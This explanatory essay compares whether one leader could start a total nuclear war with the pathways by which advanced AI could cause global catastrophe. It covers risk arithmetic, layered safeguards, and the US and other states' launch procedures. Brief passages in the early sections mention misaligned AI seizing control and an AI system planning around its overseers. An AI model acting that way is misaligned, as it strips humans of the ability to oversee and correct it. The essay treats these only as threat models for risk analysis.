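# Could one leader start a total nuclear war, and could advanced AI cause a global catastrophe? A comparison of the pathways

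## What is being compared, and how to test a catastrophe scenario

Nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are two possible causes of a global catastrophe, which here means harm on the scale of many millions of deaths or a worldwide breakdown of social and political order. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and in some of them, including the United States, one leader can legally order their use without anyone else's consent. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and the concern is mostly about what more capable systems might do, or what people might do with them.

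Whether nuclear war or an AI catastrophe looks easier to bring about depends on who has to act and what could stop them, so small errors in describing either danger change the answer. Nuclear war seems to need one person to give one order, while an AI catastrophe seems to need a long series of failures by many people, which makes nuclear war look easier to bring about. But officers can refuse an order, and software may have no conscience to appeal to, which supports the opposite conclusion.

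### The two claims

The nuclear claim is that one person, unprovoked and deliberately, could cause a total nuclear war, meaning an exchange in which nuclear powers fire most of their usable arsenals. "Unprovoked" excludes a leader who fires because a faulty warning system shows incoming missiles, and one who turns to nuclear weapons while losing a conventional war. "Total" excludes a single strike, such as one missile fired at one city. For the war to be total, the other side has to fire back, and the exchange has to continue until most of the arsenals are spent. The claim therefore depends on whether people at home obey the leader and on how people in another country, whom the leader does not command, respond.

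Writers on catastrophic risk don't always treat a leader's deliberate decision to start a nuclear war as a separate case. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) works through two nuclear examples. It classes a false alarm that triggers a launch as an accident, and a proxy war that escalates as a conflict. A leader's deliberate decision fits neither class. The closest category is "malicious" risk, in which a small group wants widespread damage. The paper also mentions in passing that a few individuals linked to a chain of command could trigger nuclear war. Whether one person could do so is disputed.

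The AI claim is broader because it holds if advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe by any one of several pathways. A pathway is a sequence of events that leads from a first failure to a catastrophe, and each event needs its own explanation. A misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might seize control. People might lose control slowly by handing over more and more of the work and decisions that institutions depend on. Or a few people might use an obedient AI to kill vast numbers of people.

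Most of these pathways involve many actors, including some that are classified as single-agent. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts six AI risks partly by whether the harm traces back to a single agent. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and sudden loss of control count as single-agent risks, and only gradual loss of control is firmly multi-agent. But "single-agent" describes the source of the harm, and other people still have to contribute. In Chin's bioweapon pathway, for example, somebody develops and releases the biological design tool that the malicious user later uses.

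The nuclear claim therefore covers only one pathway, excluding accident and escalation, while the AI claim covers many. Even if the AI claim is more likely, that alone would not show that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because nuclear war can start in other ways.

### Four outcomes that need separate evidence

Definitions of "catastrophe" vary widely in scale. Chin uses the word for harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An argument about catastrophe in the Californian sense may therefore concern an event tens of thousands of times smaller than the kind Chin describes.

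Above the level of global catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish several further outcomes:

- **Civilisational collapse** is a large and lasting decline in the organisational, technological and economic capacities that sustain global civilisation. Societies may recover from it, even after centuries. It is irreversible only if survivors have permanently lost the ability to rebuild.
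- **Human extinction** means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. A disaster that killed billions and left survivors would fall short.
- **Permanent disempowerment** means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its future and any realistic means of getting it back. People might remain numerous and well fed.

Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment are all existential catastrophes because they end humanity or permanently remove its ability to recover or to steer its future. A total nuclear war would very likely be a global catastrophe. Whether it would also be an existential one depends on what happens to the climate, the food supply and the survivors.

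Evidence for one outcome does not establish the next, because each requires an additional mechanism. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why no one would survive anywhere, even in places the first disaster barely touched. Anyone who argues that collapse would be irreversible has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that failure to recover by some date doesn't show this. Disempowerment does not belong in this sequence, since it could happen without any disaster. Heavy reliance on AI does not amount to disempowerment as long as people can still change the arrangement.

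Sienicki and Sienicki write the accounting as an identity:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe, that one in twenty such catastrophes is existential, and that there is a further 1% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe. The total existential risk is then 0.5% plus 1%, or 1.5%. Studying only the catastrophes would miss two-thirds of that risk, and quoting the 10% as the chance of extinction would overstate that chance at least sixfold.

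### Three questions

The test for each scenario below has three questions: which actors must act for it to happen, what would lead each of them to act, and which checks must fail. A check is any person, rule, device or institution that can stop a pathway at some step.

Engineers have long used methods like this. Jackson and colleagues trace them to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power plant. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree runs forward from the first failure, branching at each safety system depending on whether that system works. Chin's pathways for AI also run forward, from a hazard (such as a capable model) through an event to its consequences, and Chin marks where someone could intervene.

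Sienicki and Sienicki focus on the barriers. In their illustrative sequence for a misaligned AI, technical alignment fails first, followed by evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and finally the preservation or recovery of what is left. They do not treat every stage as necessary. A terrorist may get help from a system that works as designed, without any failure of technical alignment. Testers can also identify a danger during evaluation, only for the company to release the system anyway because it expects its competitors to release theirs.

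That last case is the reason for the question about motives. Companies, officers and presidents have motives, unlike a valve in a reactor. In their scheme, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly ask how many people it takes to cause the harm, whether those people foresee it and whether they intend it.

A fatal kitchen fire is a fair test of the method. Fire services in England attended 26,180 home fires in the year to March 2026, and 184 people died in them, according to the housing ministry's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (MHCLG, 2026). In this example, a fire starts in a pan of oil and kills somebody asleep upstairs.

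The actors are the cook, who left the pan on the heat, and whoever took the battery out of the smoke alarm, perhaps months earlier. Neither wanted a fire. The cook was tired, and the other person was probably annoyed by nuisance alarms. In a 2015 fact sheet, the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) reported that 46% of the alarms that failed to sound in a fire had missing or disconnected batteries, and that nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnection.

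Most fires don't spread far. Of the English home fires, 29% caused no fire damage, 34% damaged only the item that first caught light, and another 22% damaged no more than the room. Smoke alarms are a decent but imperfect check. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that, in fires large enough to set them off, hardwired alarms worked 94% of the time and battery-powered ones 81%. Fire crews come late, with an average response time of 9 minutes and 25 seconds for serious fires in England.

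A list of safeguards would not show that the cook's attention and the alarm are connected. Smoky cooking can start a fire, and it also gives people a good reason to take the battery out of the alarm. The most common first failure is a poor guide to the worst outcome. Cooking appliances started 42% of accidental home fires in England but accounted for 11% of the deaths, while smoking materials started 7.6% and accounted for 27%.

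Of those home fires, 2,385 were deliberate. An arsonist can choose three in the morning, block the door and take out the smoke alarm's battery, and then the 81% figure means little. Intent also matters for the best-known picture of layered safety, the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, and says the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". A leader bent on war would look for the holes, as would a terrorist with an AI model or an AI system capable of planning around its overseers.

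### The arithmetic

Every number in this part is an illustration, chosen to make the sums easy. None is an estimate of a real danger.

**Checks in series.** Suppose a catastrophe happens only if five checks all fail. Each fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, meaning that one check's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so several mediocre checks can together make an excellent system.

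That result depends almost entirely on the checks being independent. Suppose the first check still fails one time in ten but, once it has, each later one fails half the time. The chance of total failure is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 160. The correct rule is to multiply conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that each step goes wrong *given* that the earlier ones already have. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do this for extinction, multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it then becomes global and the chance that a global one then kills everybody. In his argument about power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises in the same way.

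A **common-cause failure** occurs when one event or condition disables several checks at once. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Labelled X-rays, a mark on the patient's skin and a final check of the records should all prevent it, but an emergency can weaken all three protections. The technician may mislabel the X-ray in the rush, the patient may be unconscious when someone should be confirming the mark, and the surgeon may meet the patient for the first time in the operating room.

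If the five-check example includes a 1% chance of such an event, the total risk becomes 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.00001), which is about 1%, or a thousand times the earlier figure. Halving every check's failure rate, or adding a sixth check exposed to the same event, still leaves the risk at about 1%. Reducing it substantially requires making the shared cause rarer or finding a check that it doesn't affect.

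Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten AI safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection. They tentatively find that existing techniques share many failure modes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends independent, overlapping layers of defence for general-purpose AI, but judges such methods unlikely to be enough on their own.

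**Pathways in parallel.** Unlike extra checks, extra pathways raise the risk of catastrophe, because any one of them is enough to cause it. Showing that each pathway is unlikely therefore doesn't show that the total risk is small. For example, if five independent pathways each have a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of escaping all five is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe.

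Dependence between pathways tends to have the opposite effect. If all five pathways lead to catastrophe in the same circumstances (perhaps a world with reckless developers and feeble regulators) and all fail otherwise, the total probability is 2%, compared with 10% if no two can happen together. So a shared weakness, such as poor governance, can weaken the checks on every pathway and also make it wrong to add up the pathways' probabilities as if they were unrelated.

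**Risk over time.** A small yearly risk accumulates over decades. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one occurrence in 80 years, roughly the time since the first nuclear weapons, is 1 − 0.995⁸⁰, or about 33%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 8%. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the last. That is doubtful for nuclear war, because leaders and crises change, and even more doubtful for AI, because the systems change every few months. A yearly risk of 0.5% also leaves a two-in-three chance of 80 years without the event, so a long quiet period does not prove that the risk was negligible.

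### Where the test runs out

The three questions organize an argument but do not produce a probability. Chin assigns no probability to any of the six AI risks and presents each pathway as one scenario among many. Sienicki and Sienicki also give no calibrated estimates and say their framework does not forecast extinction.

Numbers are hard to get because there has never been a total nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, so nobody can check a model's predictions against the outcome. A smoke alarm, by contrast, has a known success rate because there are thousands of house fires every year. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI risk model cannot be shown to be valid without testing it against outcomes, but its purpose is to prevent those outcomes. They also report that most current models assume the quantities in them are independent, and that this assumption "is rarely justified". Accounting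 for links between quantities is laborious because five quantities have ten pairs that might be linked, and ten have 45.

The form of the test also introduces bias. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and then its results. A list of actors and checks works well for an order passing down a chain of command, but much less well for humans slowly giving up influence, because there may be no identifiable first failure and no moment when a check visibly fails. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki leave that case out of their barrier sequence.

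Incomplete lists also bias the estimate. If an analyst forgets a pathway, the estimated risk is too low, which is why participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound. Forgetting a check makes the estimate too high, and this is easy to do when the check is a person who would balk even though no rule requires it.

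## The view that one leader could start a nuclear war

The case that one person could start a nuclear war rests mainly on the United States. *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), a short guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, explains that the president can order a nuclear strike without consulting any adviser, and that nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop the order. *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, an essay from Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, quotes Pentagon reports from 2013 and 2024 that affirm this "sole authority". France has a similar rule, though most other nuclear states seem to involve more people.

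The core of the case is the Princeton researcher Bruce Blair's account of the launch procedure. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), he argued that carrying out a strike order takes minutes, and that a deranged president could "start a nuclear conflagration that no one could forestall, veto, or stop". The legal right to order a strike would matter less if the process were slow and depended on many reluctant officials.

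### From the order to the launch

Suppose that a president decides to strike first. A military aide is always nearby with the "football", a satchel that holds the war plans, including a one-page diagram of the main options. Through the aide, the president can call an emergency conference at any hour and from almost anywhere, including a car or Air Force One. The call would normally include the secretaries of defense and state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the national security adviser and the head of Strategic Command (StratCom), which runs the nuclear forces.

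Some advisers may not join the call in time. Blair reported that in exercises and in real incidents involving missiles from North Korea and elsewhere, notification often failed to reach key advisers, and that sometimes none of them joined. The president was then alone on the call with the head of StratCom, whose job is to brief the president on the options and their consequences.

After the briefing, the president may ask for everyone's advice or no one's. People on the call can try to change the president's mind, but the president doesn't need their approval. That includes the defense secretary, who many people wrongly believe must confirm the order. Blair traces this mistake partly to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, under which the chain of command runs through the defense secretary unless the president directs otherwise.

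The president then chooses an option. The forces can carry out a preplanned option within minutes, but a new one could take hours or days to prepare, so a president in a hurry would choose a preplanned one.

Officers in the Pentagon's war room, normally led by a colonel, listen to the whole conversation and start drafting the order before the president has decided. Once the president announces a choice, they ask for a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". This check takes a few seconds and confirms that the speaker is the president, but it does not test the president's reasons or state of mind.

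The war room then sends the order directly to the launch crews, which takes a couple of minutes. The message is shorter than a tweet. It gives the war plan, the start time, a code that unlocks the weapons and another code for the crews to compare with one in their safe. If those two match, the crews assume that the order came from the president, though the message doesn't include the reason for it.

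How soon the weapons launch depends on the type of force and whether the military was already on alert. The figures are Blair's, from 2018.

| Force | Time after the president's order | What it could fire | If no alert came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles in silos | Under 5 minutes | Up to 400 missiles | Ready anyway |
| Submarines (typically two on launch-ready patrol in the Pacific) | About 15 minutes | About 200 warheads | Boats surface to confirm the order |
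| Bombers | About 8 hours | Upward of 500 weapons | Crews first need 12 to 24 hours to load them |

The last column matters a good deal for an unprovoked attack, because no alert would precede a sudden order. Blair mentions the submarines' surfacing in one sentence and doesn't estimate how long it would take, but it means the 15-minute figure does not apply to a president who acts without warning. The president could raise the alert level beforehand, but that would mean giving more orders to more people, any of whom might ask what was going on.

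So only the silo missiles could be launched within minutes of an unexpected order. But they are a poor choice for some targets. To reach North Korea, they would have to fly over Russia, which might mistake them for an attack on itself, so Blair did not expect them to be used in a strike on North Korea alone.

### Why a countermand would probably come too late

In November 2017, General Robert Kehler, a former head of StratCom, and General John Hyten, its head at the time, both said publicly that the military could refuse an illegal order to use nuclear weapons. Blair was not reassured, mostly because of the timing. Senior commanders would receive the launch order at the same moment as the crews. StratCom could rush out a cancellation, but the war room needs about two minutes to format and send an order, while the missile crews need little more than a minute to finish their checklist, so a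 cancellation prepared at the same speed would arrive after the missiles had left.

The head of StratCom would have some notice, having just briefed the president. In some circumstances StratCom also takes over the war room's job, and its commander could then withhold the order instead of trying to recall it. The colonel who would normally send the order could withhold it too. Blair's timings show that recalling an order is nearly hopeless, but not that everyone would pass it on. For that, he argued separately that military training, culture and law all instil obedience to civilian leaders.

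He also doubted that many nuclear orders would count as "illegal." Both generals spoke of refusing an unlawful order, but a terrible order can be lawful, and neither explained what would make a nuclear order unlawful. Military lawyers have already approved the target plans for use in certain circumstances. Blair estimated that those plans contain more than 1,500 aim points, many hundreds of them inside cities. An officer could still object that the approved circumstances did not exist, but a launch crew could not tell from the message whether they did.

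Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet can also transfer power to the vice president by declaring in writing that the president is unable to serve. Blair thought the launch procedure would probably be finished before they could do this.

### Why the system favours speed and civilian control

The people who built this system worried more about generals than presidents. Erin Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an explainer from the Council on Foreign Relations, that President Truman introduced sole authority at the end of the Second World War to limit what his own commanders could do. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan loosened the arrangement by giving military commanders extensive advance permission to release nuclear weapons. The US government withdrew most of that permission at the end of the Cold War because it could compromise civilian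 control.

Other protections make it much harder for a rogue officer to start a war, but they do nothing to stop an order that really comes from the president. A two-person rule prevents anyone except the president from acting alone at any step. The military also fitted bombers in 1970, silo missiles in 1977 and submarines in 1997 with locks that keep crews from using their weapons without a code. The Pentagon war room and a few alternate command centres hold those codes. The president doesn't, and so has the authority to order a strike but cannot physically fire a weapon.

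The need for speed comes from missile flight times. A missile launched from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast about 15. An attack could destroy many US silos and bombers and the communications that carry a president's orders. If a second official had to consent, somebody would have to find that official, brief them and keep them alive in those few minutes.

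That is a good argument for letting one person order retaliation, but a much weaker one for letting one person order a first strike, since a president who is not under attack does not have to act before missiles land. Blair objects that the steps are basically the same in both cases, so a president with no deadline can still use a procedure designed for one who has only minutes to decide. Dumbacher thinks that limits on a first strike may be possible, but that changes to retaliation seem unlikely.

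### Jamming the president

The same speed can put pressure on the president. Blair uses the word "jamming" for pushing a president to authorise retaliation quickly during a real or apparent attack. Jamming is associated with launch on warning, which means firing in response to signs of an attack before any warhead has landed.

The early-warning crews have three minutes from the first satellite and radar reports to judge whether North America is under attack. In some high-threat situations, the StratCom commander's briefing may last only 30 seconds, and the president may then have six minutes or less to decide. Sending the order takes about two more minutes, and the silo crews need at least one more minute. Together, these steps would take about twelve and a half minutes, nearly all the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine, leaving very little time to get the president to a phone.

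General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but that the people running operations never accepted this. They built a system that pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning, but Blair reported that nuclear exercises still included jamming.

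Dumbacher describes a less rigid system. No rule requires a president to fire on warning, and current policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack and respond later with whatever survives. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. The two accounts are compatible because Dumbacher describes what a president may do, while Blair describes what the people on the call would expect. Blair agreed that submarines can wait months for orders, but he thought the weak point was the president's ability to stay alive and in contact with them.

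To gain more time, StratCom now tries to start the process early, sometimes before a suspicious missile has left the ground. Blair wrote that, as a side effect, presidents had received several warnings of ambiguous threats over the previous decade or so, whereas during the Cold War even the really close calls did not reach the president.

Jamming is not part of the claim about an unprovoked war. It is also slightly at odds with the rest of Blair's case, because the president has too much freedom in a first strike but hardly any in a jammed response. Both problems come from leaving the decision to one person and giving everyone else so little time.

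### The debate in 2026

The war with Iran, which began with American strikes on 28 February 2026, made the argument more urgent. In January a *New York Times* interviewer had asked President Trump whether anything limited his global powers. He answered, "My own morality. My own mind," and Executive Functions argued that these were also the only constraints on his using nuclear weapons in Iran. On 7 April he threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization". In *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026), the physicist Frank von Hippel and the former Iranian negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian took this as a barely veiled threat of a massive nuclear attack on Iranian cities. The Union of Concerned Scientists called on Congress to restrain the administration.

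In May the psychologist Paul Slovic and the political scientist Rose McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that may trigger unwise use of nuclear weapons, and that the war should alert civilian and military leaders to the danger. Their argument addresses motive, which Blair's timings do not address. It is also a prediction about one man's behaviour, and some evidence points the other way. Before the war, Trump told the UN General Assembly, speaking of nuclear weapons, that "we just can't ever use them". In September the former State Department official Annelle Sheline warned that he could consider a nuclear strike on Iran but stressed that there was no evidence of a plan or an order, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Official Warns Trump Might Resort to the 'Nuclear Option'*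 (2026).

That claim also would not cover a strike meant to escape a failing war, so the Iran debate is weaker evidence about whether a leader would order a strike when no war is under way.

On 5 August, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of StratCom, previewed a Pentagon review that will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports Colby's argument that if the only options are enormous strikes, using them could cause a catastrophe out of proportion to the dispute or, more plausibly, political leaders would refuse to use them. Colby wants options that a president could rationally use and that might keep escalation under control. Correll said that more weapons for limited strikes would make an adversary less willing to use its own.

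The critics could accept Colby's premise and draw the opposite conclusion. If presidents recoil from the huge options, their reluctance is one of this system's few checks on a first strike, and smaller options would weaken it. Cirincione (2026), in *Donald Trump Will Soon Have New Ways to Start a Nuclear War*, says the plans would make nuclear war far more likely. Advisers would also have much less time to argue against a limited strike if it were planned in advance, because a preplanned option takes minutes and an improvised one takes hours or days. Congress must receive a summary of any new guidance 60 days before it takes effect.

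At the end of September the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published a statement by Colby that the Pentagon is "increasing" the nuclear options "available to the President". Klippenstein called it testimony and linked it to a closed Senate session earlier that month. Roll Call's *Pentagon official’s ‘contemptuous’ briefing sparks bipartisan ire* (2026) describes the session of 17 September as a classified briefing and quotes Senator Kevin Cramer's complaint afterwards that Colby had no opening statement. The words Klippenstein published may therefore come from a written submission rather than from anything Colby told the senators there.

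They are consistent with what he had said openly in August, and they are narrower than the headline suggests. The stated purpose is "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency", which is not a plan for an unprovoked attack. New options would not give the president any more legal authority, because the president could already order a first strike alone. Colby and Correll also said that declared policy, which already allows the United States to use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances, would stay the same.

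### From one order to a total war

Blair and the Union of Concerned Scientists argue convincingly that one person can order a nuclear strike, including a very large one, and that nobody has the legal power to veto it. The war room staff and the crews would still have to carry out the order. They would have minutes to think and no formal say in the decision, but some might refuse.

Even if everyone obeyed a president's launch order, a total nuclear war would still require the other country to fire back. Blair's timings end when the missiles leave, and what happens next depends on the country they hit. North Korea could not retaliate on anything like Russia's scale. A massive American strike on Russia or China would probably not destroy every weapon that could be used in reply. Colby came close to admitting this about China when he said that, with both countries armed, neither can "absolutely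 dominate".

It is less certain that a small strike would start a total war. Colby considers a regional nuclear conflict a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026), and his policy is based on the assumption that leaders may be able to stop such a conflict from growing. If that assumption is right, one leader could use nuclear weapons without causing a total war, but otherwise the limited strike that a president would find easiest to order could still lead to one.

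## The view that one person could not bring about total nuclear war

The case that no single person could bring about a total nuclear war is based on two facts. A leader who orders a nuclear strike needs other people to fire the weapons, and the strike becomes a total war only if another country fires back on a huge scale.

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) gives the fullest account of who must take part in a nuclear launch. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control scholar, and Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, compared the launch procedures of all nine nuclear-armed states. They call it "too simplistic" to claim that one person's orders are enough to launch a strike. They argue that this may be true legally, but that every launch physically requires the "positive participation" of a series of people, from the aide who carries the president's satchel to the officers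 with the keys.

### Authority and ability

Authority is the legal right to order a nuclear strike, and ability is the physical power to carry one out. In most nuclear-armed states, and perhaps all, different people hold the two. In the United States, for example, the president has the authority and the missile crews have the ability.

States divide control this way because two of their aims conflict. They want their weapons always to fire when the legitimate leader gives the order, even during a surprise attack, and never to fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. A general who can fire without asking can retaliate after an enemy has killed the president, but could also start a war by mistake. A lock on the weapon helps prevent unauthorized use, but makes the weapon useless if everyone who knows the code is dead.

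States have struck this balance differently at different times. From 1965 until the early 1990s, the head of the joint American and Canadian air defence command could use small defensive nuclear weapons over North America without a president's order. This authority applied only under certain kinds of attack and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders.

The usual compromise is the two-person rule, which requires at least two people to act together at a given step. Often two officers must turn keys at the same moment or each enter part of a code. In other versions, a second official, who may report to a different superior, must verify the order. A state can also send separate orders to the people who control the missiles and the people who control the warheads, as China reportedly does.

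In the United States, launching a silo missile normally takes four officers turning keys, two in each of two launch capsules. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer each enter a combination to open a double safe that contains the firing key, and four officers take part in the launch.

The coded locks on American weapons are called permissive action links. Without the code, a crew can't carry out a launch order even if they are sure it is genuine. Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as having such controls. Britain doesn't use them on its submarines, and its defence ministry argues that they aren't relevant because a launch already requires so many people to act together.

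An order that really comes from the leader passes all of these checks, however mad it is. To stop it, someone has to refuse, and it matters a good deal who does.

One refusal near the top of the chain of command can stop the whole strike, at least until the leader finds someone more willing, while a refusal near the bottom only makes the strike smaller. If crews refused to launch one silo missile in five, a figure invented for illustration, 320 of the 400 missiles in Blair's account would still be launched. Scattered refusals might not reduce the strike even that much, because in some circumstances two officers in a single capsule can launch up to 50 missiles.

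There is a little evidence that people would balk at launching. Lewis and Tertrais cite reports that American submarine captains should contact their superiors if a launch order seems out of place. At least one captain has indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification in peacetime. Blair similarly remarked that submarines would surface to confirm an unexpected order. But the statement comes from one captain, and the silo crews, who can launch soonest, have the least time to ask questions.

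### Nine states, nine arrangements

The table follows Lewis and Tertrais's account of the position in early 2019. The last column is a rough judgement of how much their evidence settles.

| State | Who may order use | Who must concur or pass on the order | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Pentagon war room authenticates and transmits; no adviser has a veto | High, though sources differ on the defense secretary's role |
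| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff help prepare the permission; the General Staff holds the codes | High on the president; low on whether the other two can block an order |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Two officials, one civilian and one military, authenticate | High; former officials reject a claim that the military chief must agree |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff reportedly enters a code; a separate chain verifies the order | High on the president; medium on the code |
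| China | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | General Staff relays the order; several steps need two officers | Medium; Xi may decide alone |
| Israel | Prime minister, with at least one other authority | Probably the defence minister | Low; no official text exists |
| India | Prime minister, through a Political Council | National security adviser may authenticate | Medium |
| Pakistan | Committee of ministers and officers, chaired by the prime minister | Consensus, or a majority if that fails; some steps need three people | Medium; much of it rests on officials' statements |
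| North Korea | Supreme leader | Unknown, perhaps the missile forces' command | Low on everything after the order |

These rules change, so parts of the table may be out of date. In 2009, for instance, Pakistan's prime minister replaced the president as chair of the country's command authority. The American entry still holds, since the Pentagon reaffirmed the president's sole authority in 2024.

Lewis and Tertrais broadly distinguish presidential systems, in which one elected person decides, from parliamentary ones, in which ministers would expect to decide together. Pakistan is the best example of a collective decision, but officers fill about half the seats on the committee, and Lewis and Tertrais think the military leadership would probably decide in practice. Britain fits the parliamentary group less well. Its cabinet tradition favours a joint decision, but the historian Peter Hennessy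 describes nuclear release as "a purely prime ministerial function".

Russia matters most here, because it is the country best able to fight a total nuclear war against the United States. In the late Soviet system, the president and the defence minister each had to send a code, and the chief of the General Staff added another. Outsiders don't know whether this is still the procedure, but if it is, a Russian president needs the active help of both officials, and either could stop the order. The president's briefcase, the *Cheget*, doesn't settle the question, because it is a communication device that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch.

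North Korea is an even harder case. Under a 2013 law, only the supreme commander can give the final order, and in 2018 Kim Jong Un said that a nuclear button was always on his desk. Nobody outside the country knows whether the button exists. North Korea is also the only nuclear-armed state that doesn't claim to have a two-person rule. That might mean Kim faces fewer checks than any other leader, or just that his government says little about its procedures.

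### From one strike to a full exchange

Even if everyone at home obeys, people in another country have to decide how to respond. *Plan A*, a Princeton University simulation by Wellerstein, Patton and colleagues, models one way a war between Russia and NATO might escalate. They estimated which weapons would go to which targets and in what order, then calculated the casualties with data from NUKEMAP, a tool for estimating the effects of nuclear explosions. The table below gives the sequence phase by phase (Glaser, 2022), with a last column added to show who could stop it.

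| Phase | What happens | Immediate dead and injured | Who could stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shots | During a conventional war, Russia fires one nuclear weapon to halt a NATO advance; NATO answers with one air strike | No separate figure | Russia's leaders and crews; then NATO's leaders, who could reply with conventional weapons or not at all |
| Battlefield use | Russia sends 300 warheads against NATO bases and troops; NATO sends about 180 | 2.6 million over several hours | Leaders on both sides, field commanders, aircrews |
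| Attacks on nuclear forces | NATO fires 600 warheads at Russia's nuclear forces; Russia launches its missiles before it loses them | 3.4 million in 45 minutes | The American president and those who transmit the order; then Russia's leaders, with minutes to decide |
| Attacks on cities | Each side aims 5 to 10 warheads at each of the other's 30 largest cities | 85.3 million in 45 minutes | Surviving leaders, commanders and submarine crews |

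The war grows only if both sides keep choosing to fight. About 93% of the immediate casualties come in the last phase, when cities are attacked, so even stopping just before then would spare most of the victims.

But the designers chose the phases themselves. They calculated how many people would die if each step followed, not how likely any step was. Sam Dudin, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, thought the whole scenario unlikely. According to RUSI's *US-Russia nuclear war would kill 34 million people within hours* (2019), he argued that the United States had avoided direct conventional war with Russia since 1950 and that Moscow didn't want a war with NATO either. These are reasons to doubt that the war would start, but they don't show that the two sides would stop once it had.

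A bigger problem with counting the steps is that a leader who wanted a total war would have no reason to begin with a warning shot. An American president could begin with hundreds of warheads aimed at Russia's nuclear forces, which is roughly where the third phase starts, and so skip most of the chances to stop. The outcome would then depend on whether the president's own forces obeyed and how Russia responded. The long chain of decisions is a good reason to doubt that a small strike would grow into a total war, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a leader could start one with a large strike.

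Killing the other side's leaders would not reliably prevent retaliation either. Russia built its Perimetr system for that situation. It works only if someone has switched it on, nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory, and contact with the political and military leadership has been lost. Officers on duty can then fire rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces. People often confuse Perimetr with "Dead Hand", a fully automatic system that Soviet planners considered but never put into service. With Perimetr, an officer could still decline to send the order, but would have to decide just after nuclear explosions in Russia and without contact with the government.

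Each British prime minister writes a letter for the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines to open if the government has been destroyed. In the past, the options put to prime ministers have included retaliating, holding fire, leaving the choice to the commander and placing the submarine under allied command. Full retaliation is therefore not certain even if the government is destroyed, but the decision may depend on a letter written years earlier.

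### Would a limited nuclear war stay limited?

American officials have long hoped that a nuclear war could be kept limited. In March 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Congress that the United States should be able to answer a limited attack with selected strikes of its own, as Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* recounts. Colby's case for more limited options in 2026 relies on much the same hope.

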